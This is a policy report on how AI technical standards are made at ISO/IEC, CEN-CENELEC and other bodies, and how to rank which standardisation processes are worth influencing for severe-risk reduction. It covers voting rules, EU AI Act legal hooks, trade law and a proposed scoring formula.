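# Which AI standardisation processes are most important to influence today, and how to identify them

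## How AI standards are made and why one must choose among them

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the way to test a child's car seat. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the most prominent publishers of standards, add to this definition that the people concerned must reach consensus on the text and a recognised body must approve it. Roberts and Ziosi use this narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. They note that other scholars count any rule by which an expert body governs practice, including the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. Here, "standard" has the narrow meaning, and "standardisation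 process" means any organised effort to write a text for many developers to follow.

ISO and IEC started work on AI standards in 2017, before most governments had an AI strategy (Ada Lovelace Institute, *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, 2023). The European Union has since given standards a role in its AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) gives an example of what the people who write these standards could decide. The Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable, and a standard could determine who must find it acceptable. People who worry about serious harm from AI therefore have good reason to try to influence these standards, but they cannot influence all of them.

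### Four kinds of text

A vocabulary standard defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines AI terms and includes an entry on bias and fairness. Its committee is now adding terms for advanced systems. Vocabulary standards give developers little to comply with, but later documents use their definitions.

A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should run its AI work, including who is responsible, how it handles risks and how it reviews itself. An auditor can certify a company against the standard without determining whether any particular model is safe.

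A test method specifies how to measure something. For example, IEEE P3419, which was still in development when Roberts and Ziosi wrote, is meant to provide criteria for evaluating large language models, the systems that generate text in products like ChatGPT.

People use "technical specification" in two ways. At ISO and IEC it is a formal category for subjects still under development. For example, ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers sources of unwanted bias in AI systems, statistical measures of it and ways to treat it. A technical specification in this sense may contain requirements, and it reaches publication by a shorter route than a full standard. The label reflects how far agreement has progressed rather than the type of content, so a test method can also be a technical specification. Roberts and Ziosi use the phrase more loosely for any text with fine-grained technical requirements,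 the layer beneath a standard. Their example is the benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, which a company could use to carry out an evaluation that a standard only outlines.

Catalogues also list technical reports, which carry similar numbers and come from the same committees but may contain no requirements or recommendations.

### Who writes them

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ISO covers most subjects, and IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint subcommittee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers. In each country, a mirror committee forms the national position and names experts for the international work.

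CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and the two pairs coordinate much of their work. CEN and CENELEC share a rulebook, *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), and a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally cited one of these standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. ETSI, the third European body, began in telecommunications. The European Union (2012) recognises only these three as European standardisation organisations. BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

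The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in networks. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers whose AI standards sometimes compete with and sometimes complement those of ISO and IEC. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the IEEE was moving faster than ISO and IEC on some topics.

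Governments and companies also write texts that serve as standards without going through any of these bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to internal governance. Government AI safety institutes publish guidance on evaluating models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, publishes technical reports. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed found these groups quicker than the formal bodies and closer to the companies that build advanced AI.

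ISO had little success in standardising the internet because support went to a newer group, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi doubt, with good reason, that AI will go the same way. Internet standards let machines connect, so companies had their own motive to agree on them. Most AI standards exist to limit harm to other people, and companies need some outside pressure to do that. The formal bodies are better placed to apply this pressure because of their links to governments and their certification schemes.

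Under a procedure that ISO (2026) announced in May, a document from outside the organisation can also become an international standard if it fills a recognised gap in a committee's programme.

### From proposal to publication

Procedures differ from body to body, though the AI Standards Hub, in *The main stages of standards development*, reduces them all to one sequence of proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and review. The fullest account of how this works is the rulebook for ISO and IEC, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO/IEC (2026) issued a new edition, in force since 5 October 2026, that sets these terms:

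| Stage | Text | Who decides | Period | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating countries | 12 weeks, or 8 | Two-thirds in favour, with experts promised by four or five of those countries |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | No fixed period | Consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | Committee chair | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus |
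| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks | Same as at enquiry |

A national body, the committee's own secretariat or certain outside organisations with liaison status can propose a project. The proposer nominates the project leader and should bring a first draft, or at least an outline. This gives the proposer an advantage, because everyone else starts by reacting to its text, and widening the scope later requires a two-thirds vote.

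The project leader then works on the text with experts in a working group, and at this stage only those taking part in the group can change the wording. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and may disagree with their country's position. A committee may also appoint a project editor, who updates the text on the group's instructions; otherwise the project leader does this.

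The work then passes to countries at the committee draft stage, which ISO/IEC describe as the principal stage for national comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and drafts keep circulating until the chair finds consensus. Under the new rules, however, the chair can skip this stage without a committee decision, so an organisation that plans to wait for the committee draft may find that none is issued.

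At enquiry, every national body may vote, including those that take no part in the committee. A national body that finds the draft unacceptable must vote against it and give technical reasons; it may not vote yes on condition that something changes. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a revised text normally goes to a final vote. The content can no longer change at that stage, so the committee keeps any technical comments for the next revision.

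That revision may be years away. From May 2027, each committee will manage its published standards using a "stability date", until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, the date can be at most five years ahead, and each confirmation can extend it by up to twelve years. A committee may start a revision before that date.

The central office now automatically cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the approval stage within 36. A committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. The comment period and the ballots alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths.

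European standards follow much the same path, except that when a standard supports a law, the Commission is involved at the start and end. It first sends the standards bodies a formal order, called a standardisation request. Experts then draft the standard under confidentiality rules and without pay from CEN or CENELEC. The draft goes to public enquiry, where each country comments and votes. Finally, after the standard is published, the Commission assesses it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

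Countries often want opposite things at that point. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk a "no" vote later. It can also drop the disputed material, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and the finished standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for. This may be the most important outcome to watch for anyone interested in serious risks, because contested passages are the most likely to be dropped.

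A formal vote used to follow the enquiry automatically. Under the procedure in CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee whose draft has passed enquiry has six weeks to choose between a formal vote and direct publication, and if it doesn't answer, publication goes ahead. In November 2026 CEN-CENELEC also announced a new, faster type of document, the European Agile Specification. Speed helps with a technology like AI, but it also gives outsiders less time to notice a draft and object to it.

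### Consensus and counting votes

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection is sustained and whether the objectors are important enough to count. If both are true, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it does not have to succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The objectors can appeal. A lone expert with a strong argument can therefore get a hearing in the working group but still lose without a vote.

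At the enquiry and approval stages, this notion no longer applies and only the vote count matters. Suppose that 30 participating countries vote on an enquiry draft, 20 for and 10 against. The draft reaches the required two-thirds but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to exactly a quarter and the draft passes.

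Each country has one vote. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Some of the experts in Roberts and Ziosi said that countries of the Global South often abstain because they have few people following the work, which leaves the result to countries that have more. Others described large technology companies placing staff in several national committees, so that one company can influence the positions of several countries. European standards instead need a weighted majority under CEN's rules, so some countries' votes count for more than others'.

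### The shortage of expert time

One of those interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Under the new ISO and IEC timetable, someone who joins a project on its first day would by then have at most a year left before the draft must reach enquiry, unless the committee obtains an extension.

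Splitting time among several working groups also works poorly. People who do not know the procedure well are easily sidelined in discussion, and members who attend irregularly tend to reopen questions that the group had nearly settled, which slows the work and presumably doesn't help their standing. Three days a month may be enough to influence one working group, but is probably too little to influence any of five.

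Most of the available projects would not be worth even the three days for someone concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many existing standards cover narrower AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or classify images. Adoption is also low. The interviewees named ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that companies have begun to use, but treated it as an exception. They also described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These accounts can't be checked against adoption data, since no public dataset records who adopts which standard, and they come from a case study of fairness in language models. Still, many of the interviewees write standards for a living, so they had an incentive to report higher adoption.

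Outsiders find it hard to choose well. Membership costs money, finished standards can cost hundreds of pounds each, and most bodies don't make their current drafts public, so newcomers often have to join a committee before they can read what it is writing. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that newcomers without inside knowledge struggle to tell where, when or whether to engage.

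## What makes a process important to influence

In an online post on safety standards for advanced AI, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung asked which standardisation processes would be most important to influence. NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework at the time. They left the question for others to answer, but suggested that the answer might depend on which standards will matter most for future frontier systems, the order in which the texts will appear, which of them will spread around the world, and whether one body's text will affect another's.

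Cihon proposed a shorter test in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019): an outsider should take part where a standard matters for the governance of advanced AI and the people already involved have no incentive of their own to get the relevant part right. He thinks standards for self-driving cars fail this test because nobody wants to publish a standard that endangers their own citizens or customers. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) ranks topics rather than processes, based on whether experts recognise a clear need for a standard, whether international involvement would improve it, whether having it soon would increase its effect, and whether the underlying science exists.

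None of these lists includes how much a text can still be changed or how many days of work changing it would take, and someone with three days a month to spend needs to know both.

### Eight criteria

The criteria below add these practical constraints to the earlier lists. "Severe risks" are risks of large-scale harm to public safety, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon.

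| Criterion | Test question | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Will a developer lose anything by ignoring the text? | A law, a contract or an insurer refers to it |
| Reach | Would it apply to frontier developers? | Its scope covers general-purpose models, and those companies send staff or cite drafts |
| Relevance to severe risks | Would following it make a disaster less likely? | The draft has requirements on dangerous capabilities, theft of models or loss of control |
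| Timeliness | Will it appear before the decisions it should guide? | The project's current stage and the committee's record on deadlines |
| Room to change it | Can a newcomer still get a requirement in or out? | The draft has not reached enquiry, and its scope leaves the subject open |
| Persistence | Will later texts copy it? | Other drafts already cite it, or another body has agreed to adopt it |
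| Cost | How many expert-days does a real chance of success take? | Meeting calendars, membership rules and the length of the draft |
| Risk of harm | Could the change leave people less safe? | Researchers dispute the method that the text would require |

A voluntary standard gets its force largely from legal hooks, the provisions in laws, contracts and court doctrine that give it practical effect. Cihon judged the ISO/IEC committee SC 42 a better place for long-term effort than the IEEE, mainly because governments write ISO standards into regulation and he could find no IEEE standard that they had used this way.

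When judging how much room there is to change a text, we should count only changes that would not happen anyway. If twenty experts are already arguing for a clause, one more adds little, however open the committee is. Cihon's point about the interests of the people already involved belongs in the criteria for this reason.

A standard's influence on later standards can matter more than its first use. IEC 61508 is a general standard on functional safety, the practice of assessing the risks of a system in operation and reducing them to a tolerable level. Committees later adapted it into ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants. Requirements in a general AI standard, good or bad, could likewise spread to industries that its drafters never considered.

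A standard can cause harm even when people follow it faithfully. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that isolated security controls can create false confidence when a standard neglects how the parts of a system fit together. Trying to influence a standard can also backfire. Committees tend to drop contested passages, so an expert who insists on a strict clause may lead the committee to drop the whole subject.

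### A formula for comparing processes

An expert's work in a committee reduces risk only if several things happen in turn. The text must come out in time, it must contain the expert's change, and developers who matter must follow it. If any of these fails, the work achieves almost nothing, which is a reason to multiply the criteria:

Value per expert-day = T × M × F × R × P × [(1 − h) × B − h × L] ÷ C

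- T is the probability that the text is ready in time.
- M is the probability that the expert's effort changes it.
- F is the probability that developers within its scope follow it.
- R is the share of frontier development within its scope, from 0 to 1.
- P is persistence: 1 if no later text copies the change, 2 if copies double its effect, and so on.
- B is the benefit if the change works, from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the largest reduction in severe risk that a single standard could plausibly bring.
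- h is the probability that the change does harm instead, and L is the size of that harm on the same scale as B.
- C is the cost in expert-days.

This report introduces the formula, and nobody has tested it against past standards. Its units are arbitrary, so its results are useful only for comparing processes.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If developers have a 60% chance of following the current draft, but only a 20% chance once it contains the expert's stricter clause, then F is 20%. Using 60% would favour ambitious changes to texts that companies will accept only while they remain weak.

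The risk of harm is inside the brackets because force, reach and persistence magnify the harm from a bad clause as well as the benefit from a good one. If a change has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 0.4 and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, the term in brackets is 0.16 rather than 0.4. If the chance of harm is above one half, the term is negative, so a more powerful process is a worse place to propose the change.

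C should be the smallest commitment that gives a real chance of success, because ten days in a working group that takes forty to influence may achieve nothing. The result is therefore an average over the whole commitment and a poor guide to the value of one extra day.

### Why adding up scores can mislead

The more familiar way to rank options is a weighted sum, which scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It can produce a different order. Suppose process A is a standard with strong legal backing that has nearly finished its final vote, while process B is a less ambitious text at an early stage. Influencing either would take 40 expert-days, neither has successors, and the changes carry no risk of harm.

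| | Ready in time (T) | Room to change (M) | Force (F) | Reach (R) | Benefit (B) | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.012 |
| Process B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.045 |

The sum ranks A first because four high marks make up for one very low one. In practice they can't, because an expert who joins A has a 2% chance of changing anything. The product puts B ahead by a factor of almost four, and B would keep its lead unless it took nearly four times as many days.

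The sum would correctly rank B first if room to change counted for more than about 40% of the total and the other criteria shared the rest equally. But these weights would also raise the score of a process that is wide open to change even if nobody will ever follow its text.

Multiplying the numbers also multiplies their errors. If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32, and B's lead would no longer look secure. The formula is therefore better for ruling out processes with one near-fatal weakness than for ranking the rest.

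### Can standards spread safety practice?

All of this assumes that standards can change what companies do, as Cihon argued they can. Because most safety standards burden the companies that follow them for the benefit of others, he looked for standards of this kind that had spread anyway.

His main example is ISO 14001, on environmental management. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility can cost over $100,000. Companies paid partly because a certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in the same year. A rule in one large market can also spread because the companies subject to it want their competitors to face the same rule. After the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global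 ban.

These figures show that companies adopted the standards, but not how much pollution or how many break-ins the standards prevented. Cihon himself wrote that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of open research questions, knew of no statistical estimate of how standards without legal force affect accident rates, and concluded that people should be extremely uncertain about how useful such standards are. B in the formula is therefore a rough guess for every process, and a voluntary standard should get a high F only if there is a specific reason to expect compliance.

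Cihon also found that market pressure to follow a standard weakens as the activity it covers gets further from an ordinary sale. Few customers can demand a certificate for a research project as they can for a product. The world trade rules that favour international standards also leave out fundamental research, because they cover only products and closely related processes. Cihon knew of no precedent for a standard governing how people do such research and thought one would take a concerted effort by AI researchers. Some severe risks arise while a frontier developer is still training a model or using it internally, so a text that applies only at the point of sale should get a lower value for B.

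Cihon was optimistic about room to change. Formal bodies generally require technical reasons for a change, and he argued that this can give a single researcher unusual influence. But technical knowledge alone is a poor reason to assign a high value to M, because groups easily sideline members who don't know the procedure. Cihon also listed money, timely information and knowledge of the institution as requirements for influence, and he thought that AI researchers lacked the last two.

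### Do the existing bodies miss the most advanced systems?

O'Keefe and colleagues suspected that, by default, the existing standards bodies would not deal adequately with the safety of what they call transformative AI. As they describe it, safety rules in the United States often begin when industry experts converge on good practices. Private standards bodies turn some of these into standards, and lawmakers then refer to the standards in regulation. International bodies may later try to harmonise the results. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if nobody brings the best practices for advanced AI to the standards bodies, lawmakers may overlook them.

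They recommended starting early because building up people and institutions takes years. They thought that waiting to add standards until researchers had solved the safety problems would make adoption slower and patchier. They proposed that safety researchers join existing standards bodies and that someone examine whether those bodies are adequate. If they are not, a new body could focus on advanced AI, publish its standards for free, update them very quickly and state how far each one reduces the worst risks.

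They conceded that industry employees are heavily represented in private standards bodies, which raises the risk of capture, and that the process is slow, favours uniformity over experiment and gives the public little say. They also warned that safety researchers' time is valuable and shouldn't be moved into standards work lightly, which is why cost belongs in the formula.

Later work gives the prediction some support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), still notes a lack of relevant standards for frontier AI safety, while car makers have ISO 26262. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk management methods for frontier AI as comparatively limited. The standards bodies may have neglected advanced AI, or there may have been too little settled practice for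 them to write down, and neither paper's observation settles which. Sending experts to a committee would help with neglect but would do less about missing science.

In a comment beneath the post, Cihon welcomed the renewed call but wrote that standards have difficulty influencing the leading organisations, because good practices usually start there and standards then spread them to everyone else. Using standards to improve the alignment of the most advanced systems would therefore be unusual, though he didn't think it impossible. He agreed that a dedicated body could make sense, and suggested prioritising CEN and CENELEC because he expected people outside Europe to use the standards for the EU AI Act too.

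If he is right, a process can cover every frontier developer and still achieve little, because its text describes what those developers already do. B must therefore measure how much the standard changes what a company would otherwise do. Improving weaker developers' practices still has value where they may soon build dangerous systems, so R should include companies close behind the leaders.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that leading AI companies still have something to learn. It compares the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

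Some frameworks went further than the general risk standards by providing for the reporting of serious incidents, which those standards did not explicitly address, or by including outside testing, which they rarely mention. But the frameworks often did not explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most addressed only vaguely, or not at all, whether the people responsible would have enough resources. Standards from older industries have well-developed requirements on these matters.

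This suggests that Cihon's limitation applies more to techniques for testing and securing models than to risk management, where a standard could require something new even of the leading companies. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Ziosi and colleagues compared what companies had published, and a company may do more or less in practice than its framework describes.

### The Oxford interviews

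The study by Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi offers the broadest evidence on how far formal standards bodies can deal with advanced AI. They interviewed 50 people, chosen for variety rather than at random. Some wrote standards in the formal bodies, others worked in rival institutions such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry. This mix helped to balance the views of people who write standards for a living. The interviews covered current AI standards, how well they apply to advanced systems, and whether formal bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps.

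The interviewees credited the formal bodies with a strong reputation among governments and companies, robust procedures, broad international membership and a record of influential standards. They also identified four weaknesses. Two of these, low adoption and unequal participation, follow largely from the incentives and shortages of time described earlier. On adoption, the interviewees added that users felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from different institutions, and that developers change their language models so often that a certificate might lose its value soon after an auditor issues it.

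The other two weaknesses were in handling disputes over values and keeping up with the technology. Formal bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, which works badly when they disagree about what is fair. One interviewee pointed to the US four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. The interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Roberts and Ziosi note that ISO's faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development and bring less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

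They conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on well-established ("trailing-edge") problems and set higher-level rules for process and management. Consortia and government AI safety institutes should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, in partnership with the formal bodies. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil society, already have liaisons with the ISO and IEC committee, but links with the safety institutes appeared weak. An expert who wants better tests for dangerous capabilities may be able to do more outside the formal bodies, while someone concerned with who can stop a release may do better within them.

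The fairness case study was not designed to represent every area of AI. Its finding about values probably applies least well to other areas. Countries disagree about fair hiring, but hardly any want a model to help strangers make a pathogen, although they may well disagree about how much risk to accept. The finding about speed seems likely to apply more widely, since tests for dangerous capabilities have to keep up with the same changing models. The study also reports what "some" or "many" interviewees thought without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell which weakness they considered the worst.

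### Do early standards freeze immature methods?

A standard written before the science is ready may force companies to adopt a poor method and keep using it for years. NIST warns that such a standard may be unhelpful, counterproductive or even technically incoherent. The Business Roundtable, which represents large US companies, told NIST that it supported filling gaps in scientific understanding before writing standards. Companies have an interest in postponing requirements, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations of frontier systems differ substantially in methods, purpose and even terminology.

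The objection is strong for some subjects and weak for others. NIST sorted topics into three tiers: ready to standardise now, in need of more scientific work, and in need of significant foundational research. Terminology, risk management and testing are in the first tier. Within testing, NIST considered general methods ready, such as ways to show that a test measures what it claims to. It thought more work might be needed on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on measuring how well safeguards hold up. Techniques for explaining a model's decisions are in the third tier.

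The exceptions include much of what people worried about severe risks most want to standardise. These judgements date from July 2024, and the April 2025 edition by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts made only minor editorial changes, so anyone using the tiers now should recheck each topic.

A process standard poses less of this danger than a test method. It can require a company to justify its tests, record the results and name the person who decides on release, without fixing which test to use. NIST considers such frameworks especially important while good measurements are missing. Cihon argued that writing down today's best safety practices, however tentative, would be better than having none, provided nobody expects too much of them. This argument is reasonable for a checklist that prompts people to think, but much less convincing for a pass mark, which a company could use to claim that a dangerous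 model is safe.

Staying away may not stop a premature standard, because the other members can keep writing it. An expert who thinks a method is immature can argue for removing it, for moving it to a technical report, where it would not be a requirement, or for setting an early stability date. Preventing a bad requirement counts as a benefit in the formula just as much as adding a good one.

Waiting also has drawbacks. *AI Security Priorities* recommends timing standards so that security requirements are in place before vulnerable systems are widely used. Whether to wait depends on how mature the method is, which people currently mostly have to guess. NIST applied its own criteria qualitatively and called for more rigorous ways to assess readiness. In his comment on the post, Cihon proposed a recurring survey in which experts would rate the maturity of candidate safety practices and their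 priority for standardisation. The results would be a better basis for h than one person's judgement.

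## How a standard comes to bind developers

To estimate F, the probability that developers follow a text, it helps to start with an obligation that frontier developers already have and then find the texts that specify what it requires. Starting from the text is less reliable, because promoters of almost any AI standard can name a law it might one day support.

The EU AI Act, for example, obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. To find the process that shapes how this duty is applied, one can ask who decides whether a provider has done enough, which documents that official must accept as evidence, and who is writing those documents. In May 2026 these questions led to a voluntary code of practice, because the European standards then in development covered high-risk systems instead.

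### The EU's presumption of conformity

The strongest route is Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act. Companies that follow a cited harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request) are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that a system falls short.

A company may use another method, but it must then prove compliance itself, as the Romanian news site Gândul notes in *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. It can be fined for breaching the Act's duties, in most cases up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but not for departing from a standard. A large developer with good lawyers may therefore prefer to argue its own case. Providers of certain biometric systems have less choice, because Article 43 lets them assess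 themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, they need an outside body to do it.

Article 40 covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this summer's amendments keep the rule that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer in California would therefore have reason to follow a European standard for its models, if one existed.

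A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it, and the Commission can decline to do so. Gândul reports that about 3,650 of the roughly 27,000 European standards, or 14%, are harmonised.

Commission officials also attend JTC 21 meetings as counsellors and observers, and the Commission maintains that they do not take part in the drafting. But *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that EU officials joined working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, in ways that the EU itself admits were exceptional. Most interviewees would only talk off the record, so readers can't check how much the officials changed. Still, someone who wants to change a European standard should consider approaching the Commission as well as a national committee.

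Consumer groups want the Commission to keep this power. One of them, ANEC, also wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the consultants who now assess harmonised standards (*ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC).

Even a cited standard may cover only part of a duty. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers the legal requirements. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to those requirements. Suppose a standard has clauses on accuracy and on resistance to attack, but the annex lists only the accuracy clauses. A company that follows the whole standard must still prove separately that its system resists attack. An expert who gets a new clause into a draft should check that the annex links it to a requirement.

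The same rule limits the damage when a committee drops a contested subject. The company still has the legal duty but loses an agreed way to show compliance.

### Common specifications as the fallback

If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, which Article 41 of the Act calls common specifications. The Commission adopts them by implementing act, a type of regulation that it makes under an existing law after national representatives vote on the draft.

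As adopted in 2024, Article 41 allows the Commission to issue common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a text that did not comply with the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are somewhat harder to ignore because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

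The Commission cannot use Article 41 merely because a standard treats catastrophic risk weakly. Unless the weakness also affects fundamental rights, the Commission would have to show that the standard falls short of its request, so the wording of the request matters a great deal. Article 40 requires the Commission to consult stakeholders while it prepares a request. For people concerned with frontier models, a day spent on this consultation may offer more influence than a day spent on the later committee work, since a committee can easily leave out a subject that the request doesn't mention.

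In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including tests for HIV. It may also come under pressure to use them for AI, because the duties for high-risk systems will now start whether or not the standards are ready. GALA's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's proposal to start these duties only after it had confirmed that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The Council and Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If JTC 21 is late, experts may need to take their arguments to Commission officials and national governments instead.

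### The proposal to change the European system

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs how it requests and cites standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that the current law has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, and that the legal status of harmonised standards has become uncertain. The main changes, as EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), could alter several of the criteria for choosing a process:

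| Proposed change | Possible effect on AI standards |
|---|---|
| Companies could use interim outputs to support conformity | Early drafting would matter more, because a text could have legal effect before the full standard is finished |
| The Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications, under set conditions | Documents from consortia could gain force in the EU |
| Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised | Experts could work through a body other than CEN, CENELEC or ETSI |
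| The law would clarify when common specifications can serve as a fallback | More decisions might move from committees to the Commission |
| Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities | Taking part might become cheaper for outsiders |

Eunews adds in *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) that deadlines would be binding and that the Commission could send some requests directly to bodies other than the three it now recognises. Companies would also get free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. This access would help outsiders judge finished texts but not drafts.

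The Commission estimates that the changes would reduce the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The estimate covers every industry, and the Commission wants the proposal to pass. Even if the estimate is right, a standard requested in January 2027 would arrive around January 2031, after frontier developers had probably replaced their models several times. Interim outputs may therefore matter more for AI than the shorter development time.

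Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal before it becomes law, and interest groups are contesting its contents. In October, the business association SMEunited warned that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation (statement carried by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations were still asking on 3 December for stronger representation of small firms. Any rating of a European process should use the present rules and treat the reform as a possibility.

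### International trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds governments rather than developers. Under Article 2.4, a government that imposes technical rules on products must use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete as a basis for them, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, such as protecting human safety. Article 2.5 gives governments a further reason to follow the standards. If a rule has such an objective and follows the international standard, a country that challenges it must rebut the presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

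A dispute about sardines shows how much this can constrain a government. The EU allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for only one species, while an international food standard also allowed it for others if the label distinguished them. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU's rule was not based on the standard because it contradicted it. The Appellate Body also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard is effective and appropriate, which Peru had done.

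In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a text counts as an international standard only if the body that issued it is open to at least all WTO members. ISO, IEC and ITU have a good claim to meet this test. A consortium of AI companies that chooses its own members does not, and neither does a national agency such as NIST.

Governments could base their rules on a strong international standard for protecting models from theft, which would give them some protection against legal challenge. If the standard were weak, exporters could cite it against stricter national rules, although a government could reply that the standard was ineffective.

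This argument is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. The agreement covers goods, while a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, for which the trade rules on standards are weaker. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. Article 2.4 by itself therefore justifies only a small increase in F.

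International standards have a more direct route into Europe. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links IEC with CENELEC. One organisation can lead a project while both put the text to a vote, so the same document may become both an international and a European standard. European standards can also refer to international ones. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a text, its members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Hennessy and Mügge note that the two agreements give ISO and IEC priority in developing harmonised standards.

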